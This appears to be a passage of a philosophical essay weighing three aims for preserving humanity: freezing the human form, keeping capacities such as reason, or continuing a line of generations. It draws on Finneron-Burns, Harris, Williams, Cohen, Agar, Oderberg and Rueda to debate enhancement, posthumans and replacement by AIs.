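In the impermanence version of the argument, the present human form can be dismissed because it is a passing stage. This assumes that nothing can matter for its own sake if it will end. But everyone dies, and people don't love a friend less for being mortal. If the assumption were true, no individual would matter for their own sake, which hardly anyone believes.

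The human form might be a stage in something longer and still have final value, meaning value for its own sake. Parents can treasure the year their child is four for its own sake, yet have no reason to prolong it. So even if the human form has final value, humanists still have to explain why people should keep it instead of enjoying it while it lasts.

The philosopher Johann Frick, whose work Finneron-Burns discusses, thinks humanity has final value. He points out that people can cherish or protect something without wanting more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza doesn't need a second one. Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. A forest lasts only if new trees replace those that die, and humanity lasts only if people have children.

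People can want to keep different things about a forest. Suppose an oak wood is slowly turning into a beech wood. One ranger pulls up every beech seedling so that the wood will stay as it is. Another cares only about shade, birdsong and clean water, and would accept a plantation of foreign trees that supplied them. Their colleague wants this particular wood to go on seeding itself, whatever mixture of trees it ends up with. Humanists could similarly have any of three aims:

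- freezing the form, so that human bodies, brains and genes stay much as they are today
- keeping certain capacities, such as reason, humour and affection, in whatever beings have them
- keeping a continuous line of people, in which each generation raises the next and people choose how they change

### The case against preserving the form

In a 2013 passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom argued against caring about the species as such. Biologists often put animals in the same species if they can interbreed, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that this test identifies what people have reason to value. If humanity's descendants could no longer interbreed with people like us, that "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". If a mutation spread through the Americas and its only effect was to stop people there from having children with anyone from elsewhere, there would be two species by that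 test. Some couples would be heartbroken, but friendship, music and science would go on as before.

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar view in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He cares about humans because they are the only known beings who can respond to moral reasons and decide to do what is best. If people ever give rise to other moral agents, he wants the word "humanity" to include them. This could cover AIs, but only those that respond to moral reasons, not those that merely write good essays about ethics.

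David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in the 1980s that evolution leaves no fixed human nature to preserve. A species is a lineage, so people belong to it by ancestry, whatever their traits. Any trait proposed as the human essence is likely to be missing in some people or present in other animals. Newborns can't speak, for example, and crows make tools. Even a trait that everyone shares today could vary later, because mutation keeps producing variety. Blood group B was once very rare in West Eurasia, yet nobody thinks its carriers are less human than people with group O.

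Hull's argument refutes the claim that people would lose their essence if they changed. But someone who doesn't believe in essences could still want people to stay as they typically are now, just as a gardener can want to keep a variety of rose.

UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, seemed to want something like this in 1997, when it declared the human genome part of humanity's heritage. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports that the agency's bioethics committee hoped to safeguard "the integrity of the human species". In *Taking the "Human" Out of Human Rights* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris calls the idea of preserving the genome absurd. One difficulty is that there is no single human genome. *Is selecting better than modifying?* explains that an average person's DNA differs from the standard reference version in 4.1 to 5 million ways, and that the reference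 version is only a snapshot of a genome that keeps changing.

UNESCO's committee knew that the genome evolves, however. It was probably more worried about deliberate interference, which a law can forbid without requiring the genome to stay as it is. The history of eugenics gave the committee good reason to worry. The lawyer George Annas and two colleagues went further and called inheritable genetic modification a "crime against humanity", because they thought human rights depend on a shared human nature. Hull saw no such connection and asked why people would have to be essentially alike to have the same rights. Harris also wants to separate rights from species, partly because he expects new kinds of beings who will deserve rights.

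### Harris's ape ancestor

Harris welcomes the prospect of new beings. In *Who's afraid of a synthetic human?* (Harris, 2008), he predicts that there will one day be no more human beings and says this is nothing to worry about, as long as whoever replaces them is better. He thinks "enhancement evolution", in which people choose the changes, could produce a new species before the end of this century.

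Harris's best-known argument for this attitude, in his book *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), uses an image from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A woman on the coast of East Africa holds her mother's hand, her mother holds her grandmother's, and so on in a line running inland. If each person takes up a yard, the line reaches the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees in less than 300 miles. Harris imagines that this ape had considered her own kind so special that nothing better should ever replace it. If she had got her way, there would be no people. He argues that we are glad she didn't, so we shouldn't preserve ourselves at the expense of better successors.

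But being glad to exist is a poor test of whether the events that led to one's existence were good. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive without approving of the war that drove them there. Carlsmith's reply to Hanson about the ancient Greeks also applies to Harris, since even successors devoted to causing as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. Carlsmith's test is whether the ancestors would approve on reflection.

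That is hard to apply to an ape, because an ape who could reflect on human history would already have a mind much like ours. If we go by what apes seem to care about, such as food, safety and their young, the result is mixed. Her living descendants include eight billion people but at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, largely because people hunt chimpanzees and cut down their forests. She might well have wanted to protect the descendants who stayed more like her. Harris himself expects the new species to live alongside humans before replacing them, so people who stayed as they are could end up in the chimpanzees' position.

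Harris is still right that preserving a form forever has a downside. If the ape's descendants had all stayed like her, there would have been no music or medicine, and freezing the human form might prevent something just as valuable. That is a reason to leave room for improvement, but it doesn't show that any particular successor would be better.

### Why bodies might matter

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She reaches this definition by asking when humanity would have ended. If a catastrophe left only one man and one woman, who could never rebuild the population, the species would survive for a while, but most people would think humanity was over. She thinks humanity would also be over if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if every future life were wretched, so having human bodies is not enough.

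Finneron-Burns imagines conscious machines that think, create and flourish after the last human has died. Bostrom and Ord could say that humanity had survived, but she says it would have ended, and that this future would be no better than ordinary human extinction.

| What happens | If humanity means all living *Homo sapiens* | If humanity means reason, culture and flourishing in any being | If humanity means human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
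|---|---|---|---|
| Only one couple survives and can't rebuild the population | Survives for now | Probably ends | Ends |
| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Everyone leads a wretched life | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Conscious, flourishing machines replace people | Ends | Survives | Ends |
| People slowly evolve into another flourishing, thinking species | Ends | Survives | Depends on whether the new bodies count as human |

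As the last row shows, Finneron-Burns gives little support to keeping the human form as it is. She insists on human bodies but doesn't say how much they could change before they stopped being human.

Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who includes bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter. Even people who hold what Torres calls a further-loss view might not miss bodies if machines took over everything people do. Drawing on the British philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that whether humans or machines write symphonies may not matter to the universe, but it can matter to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind.

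### Williams on taking sides

Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, replies to philosophers who compare favouring one's own species with racism. Williams accepted that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but he thought nothing else did either, because the universe has no point of view. He held that people have to judge from a human standpoint.

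He also thought the comparison with racism was mistaken. Racists seldom treat skin colour as a sufficient reason for anything, and usually add false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they dislike. By contrast, "she is a human being" is a sufficient reason for pulling a stranger out of a river.

Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who took charge of the Earth and concluded that it would be better without people. He thought that asking "Which side are you on?" would be a better response than checking whether the aliens had calculated correctly.

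The philosopher Julian Savulescu disagreed with Williams's essay in 2009, writing that if beings with vastly better lives were possible, people might have reason to create or save them instead of continuing the human line. The disagreement is partly about whether loyalty can be a reason. Most people think it can be within families. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's, although he may not push the other child back in. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to make way for AIs, but not cruelty to conscious ones.

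Loyalty doesn't require anyone to stay the same, though. A grandmother stays on her grandchildren's side even if they grow taller than she is and speak another language. Williams's essay therefore gives people a reason to resist being replaced by outsiders, but hardly any reason to stop their own descendants from changing.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

In an essay published in 2011, the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended one conservative attitude. He thought people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. If a museum burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, the total value of its collection would rise, but the museum would still have done something regrettable. In Cohen's view, its directors would have cared about value in general and not about the particular painting.

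This attitude counts against replacing humanity with AIs. Suppose AIs would be 10% happier than people and equally numerous. Someone who wanted only to maximise happiness would favour the exchange, while someone who shared Cohen's attitude would refuse it. Cohen didn't think existing things should always be preserved, so a large enough gain might change his answer, but his attitude doesn't determine how large it would have to be.

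Whether Cohen's attitude also counts against evolution depends on which particular thing people want to keep. Cohen, for example, had owned a pencil eraser for 46 years and said he would hate to lose it, even if someone offered him a perfect copy. By then it had become round and dingy, so he was attached to the eraser itself, not to its original shape. Someone attached to humanity in the same way would have reason to keep the human line going while letting the human form change.

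### Agar on lives of a human size

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which he defines as improving people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) explains that Agar's case depends on a kind of relativism, on which members of one species can be right to value experiences that have no value for members of another.

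A couple may treasure the winter they spent learning to dance together. Someone who could master any dance in a minute could never have that experience, and might not see why anyone would want it. So the couple would have a reason to refuse that ability, even if it made them better dancers.

Agar's argument works best against sudden change. A person who underwent radical enhancement could lose interest in much of what had given their life meaning, and parents who radically enhanced a child might find they had little in common with them. If humans evolved over a million years, nobody would go through this. Each generation would grow up with its own abilities and could share most of its pleasures with its parents. If what is worth valuing depends on the species, later people would have valuable experiences of their own, so Agar's relativism gives no reason to think their lives would be worse.

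### Oderberg's wider definition of human

All these arguments assume that people's descendants could stop being human. Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, argues that they couldn't, at least while they had bodies and could reason. He follows Aristotle in defining a human being as a rational animal, and he thinks any rational animal counts as human.

The 17th-century philosopher John Locke disagreed. He thought a parrot that could hold a rational conversation would be a person but not a human, because being human also requires a certain shape. Oderberg answers with an imaginary creature called Glog, which has three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a round body made of clay. It feeds on helium and floats by magnetism. Glog can reason, so it will make plans, wonder about its own death and try to talk to anyone it meets. With the right equipment, people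 could reply. Oderberg concludes that Glog is human and differs from us as a Great Dane differs from a Chihuahua.

An enhanced person would resemble us far more than Glog does. They might be much cleverer and stronger, but Oderberg holds that no difference of degree can create a new species. Only an angel or God could be both superior to humans and different in kind.

If he is right, the human form in his sense is much more durable than the impermanence version implies, because it would survive any evolution that left people able to reason. But a definition can't determine what people should care about. Couples who would be dismayed to learn that their descendants will look like Glog won't feel much better if they're told that Glog is human.

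The definition may also include more than humanists want. Oderberg doubts that anyone could transfer a person's mind to a machine, but he says that such a person would still need a body that could perceive and act, and he sees no reason to deny that she would be one of us. Finneron-Burns would say that a world containing only such people had lost humanity. An AI that could truly think and feel, in a suitable robot body, might also count as human by Oderberg's reasoning.

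Oderberg's definition counts enhanced people as human, so he thinks that if they tried to dominate everyone else, the conflict would be a civil war. Civil wars are often more bitter than wars against outsiders. Even without fighting, he expects resentment, because people mind extreme wealth more in their own country than abroad. His argument depends on each side recognising the other as human, which people have often failed to do. In 1906, for example, the Bronx Zoo put Ota Benga, an African man, on display with an orangutan.

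### Is there a duty to create better successors?

Some philosophers think that people should try to create better successors, not just allow them. Savulescu argues that parents who are going to have a child should choose the child with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda extends this to humanity as a whole, arguing that if humanity is going to have descendants anyway, it should aim for those who would have the best lives, and that these might be posthumans. He calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than ours.

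For someone who wants to maximise total happiness, this could become a duty to bring about human extinction. If posthumans were twice as happy as people, five billion of them would have as much total happiness as ten billion humans. Continuing to have human children would then waste resources that could support posthumans. Rueda states the principle in order to reject it, and raises three objections.

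One objection to replacing humans with posthumans is that the transition would be harmful. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, with a risk of new hierarchies or violence. A supporter could reply that governments might reduce these problems, and that a world with both groups might be better than one without posthumans. But the principle calls for complete replacement, so anyone who refused would be an obstacle to it.

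Rueda also thinks the principle is unfair to the generations in between. They would pay for the programme with money they could have spent on reducing poverty or limiting climate change, and animals would suffer in the research. These generations might benefit from some of the enhancements. But an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway, and then they would have sacrificed for posthumans who never existed.

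His remaining objection is that nobody knows what posthumans would value. The philosopher Jonathan Glover warned against planning utopias for future generations who probably won't share our values. Bostrom replies that people already value intelligence, health and long life, and so have reason to want more of them. Yet he says that humans can't imagine posthuman abilities, just as chimpanzees can't imagine human ones. If so, it is hard to be confident about what would make a posthuman life go well. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied with themselves and feel obliged to make way for something better.

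Uncertainty about future values is a good objection to Rueda's principle, but it is also an objection to fixing the human form forever, because anyone who did so would be deciding for people whose values they can't know. The uncertainty is a better reason to leave later generations able to choose for themselves.

Rueda leaves one problem unsolved. Many people accept moderate enhancements but don't want a new species, and moderate changes could add up to a new species over a very long time. They might call this an unintended side effect, though Rueda doubts that this excuse works for people who claim to care about the far future. The problem arises only for those who want to keep the species. Someone who wants to keep a continuous line of people would not have failed if a new species arose this way.

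### Which aim should a humanist choose?

Freezing the human form has the least support. It would require people to correct new mutations in every generation and give up improvements that almost everyone would want. In *Getting better all the time*, for example, Harris mentions research on making human cells resistant to HIV and cancer. A humanist who opposed such a change just because it altered the human form would be valuing the form more than the people who have it.

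Keeping human capacities is a more attractive aim, but few humanists would be satisfied with it alone. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that if artificial beings would live much better lives than humans, humanity should engineer its own extinction to free resources for them. Anyone who cares only that reason, art and happiness exist somewhere will find this argument hard to resist, so humanists who reject its conclusion must care about something else too.

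Frick describes a case that suggests connections between generations may matter as well as human capacities. In it, each generation lives without any knowledge of the ones before it and has to start from nothing. Everyone can reason, love and make art, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by humanity has gone. Nobody could finish a cathedral their grandparents had begun, or improve on an old recipe. A continuous line of people would preserve both the connections and the capacities.

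The connections in Frick's case come more from memory and upbringing than from DNA, so perhaps AIs that learned from people could join the line, much as adopted children join a family. But a family continues after it adopts a child, while the line of people would end if AIs replaced all human children.

It is harder to say what it means for people to choose their changes. Nobody chooses their own genes, and parents and ancestors have always shaped people without asking them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement partly because the child can't consent. He fears that children designed by their parents would feel that someone else had co-authored their lives. Harris replies that children can't consent to being left unenhanced either, and that few would survive to adulthood if parents needed their consent to vaccinate them.

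Harris is right that consent can't decide the matter, but Habermas's worry still applies to some enhancements more than others. Resistance to cancer would help a child in almost any life, while a body designed for basketball would suit the parents' plans and perhaps not the child's. Rueda and two colleagues similarly argue that enhancement should give people capabilities they can use to pursue whatever kind of well-being they value. On that approach, parents would choose the changes but favour those that left their children with more choices.

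Choosing also has an advantage over leaving everything to natural selection. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post on humane evolution argues that selection can only react to what has already happened, whereas people can prepare for a danger before it arrives. Their foresight is limited, but others can hold them responsible for how they use it.

Social pressure could make these choices less free than they look. In *Beyond Mankind* (Rubin, 2008), a critical review of Harris's book, Charles Rubin uses the history of washing as an example. People who keep to standards of cleanliness that were once normal in Europe can now lose their jobs and, in bad cases, custody of their children. Most people are glad that standards rose, but anyone who preferred the old ones has little choice. Rubin expects people without enhancements to face similar pressure.

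Harris's answer is to share the benefits. Candles gave the first people who had them an advantage, because they could work and read after dark. He says the solution was fair working hours and public lighting, not a ban on candles. This is a good answer for inventions that people can start using at any age. But changing genes that affected how an adult's brain grew is much harder than giving that adult a lamp, so a government would have to offer genetic enhancements before birth and protect families who refused them.

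Allen Buchanan thinks events have largely settled whether to enhance people, and would prefer to discuss how to do it well. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that enhancement in one country would affect all the others, so people everywhere should keep asking whether to do it at all. A humanist who wants people to choose their changes should agree with the reviewer, because people who can't refuse a change haven't chosen it.

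Continuing the human line could conflict with letting people choose their future. If everyone freely decided to have no children and to leave the world to AIs, they would have chosen their future, but the human line would end. A humanist who cares most about choice would have to accept that decision, while one who cares most about continuity would try to talk them out of it.
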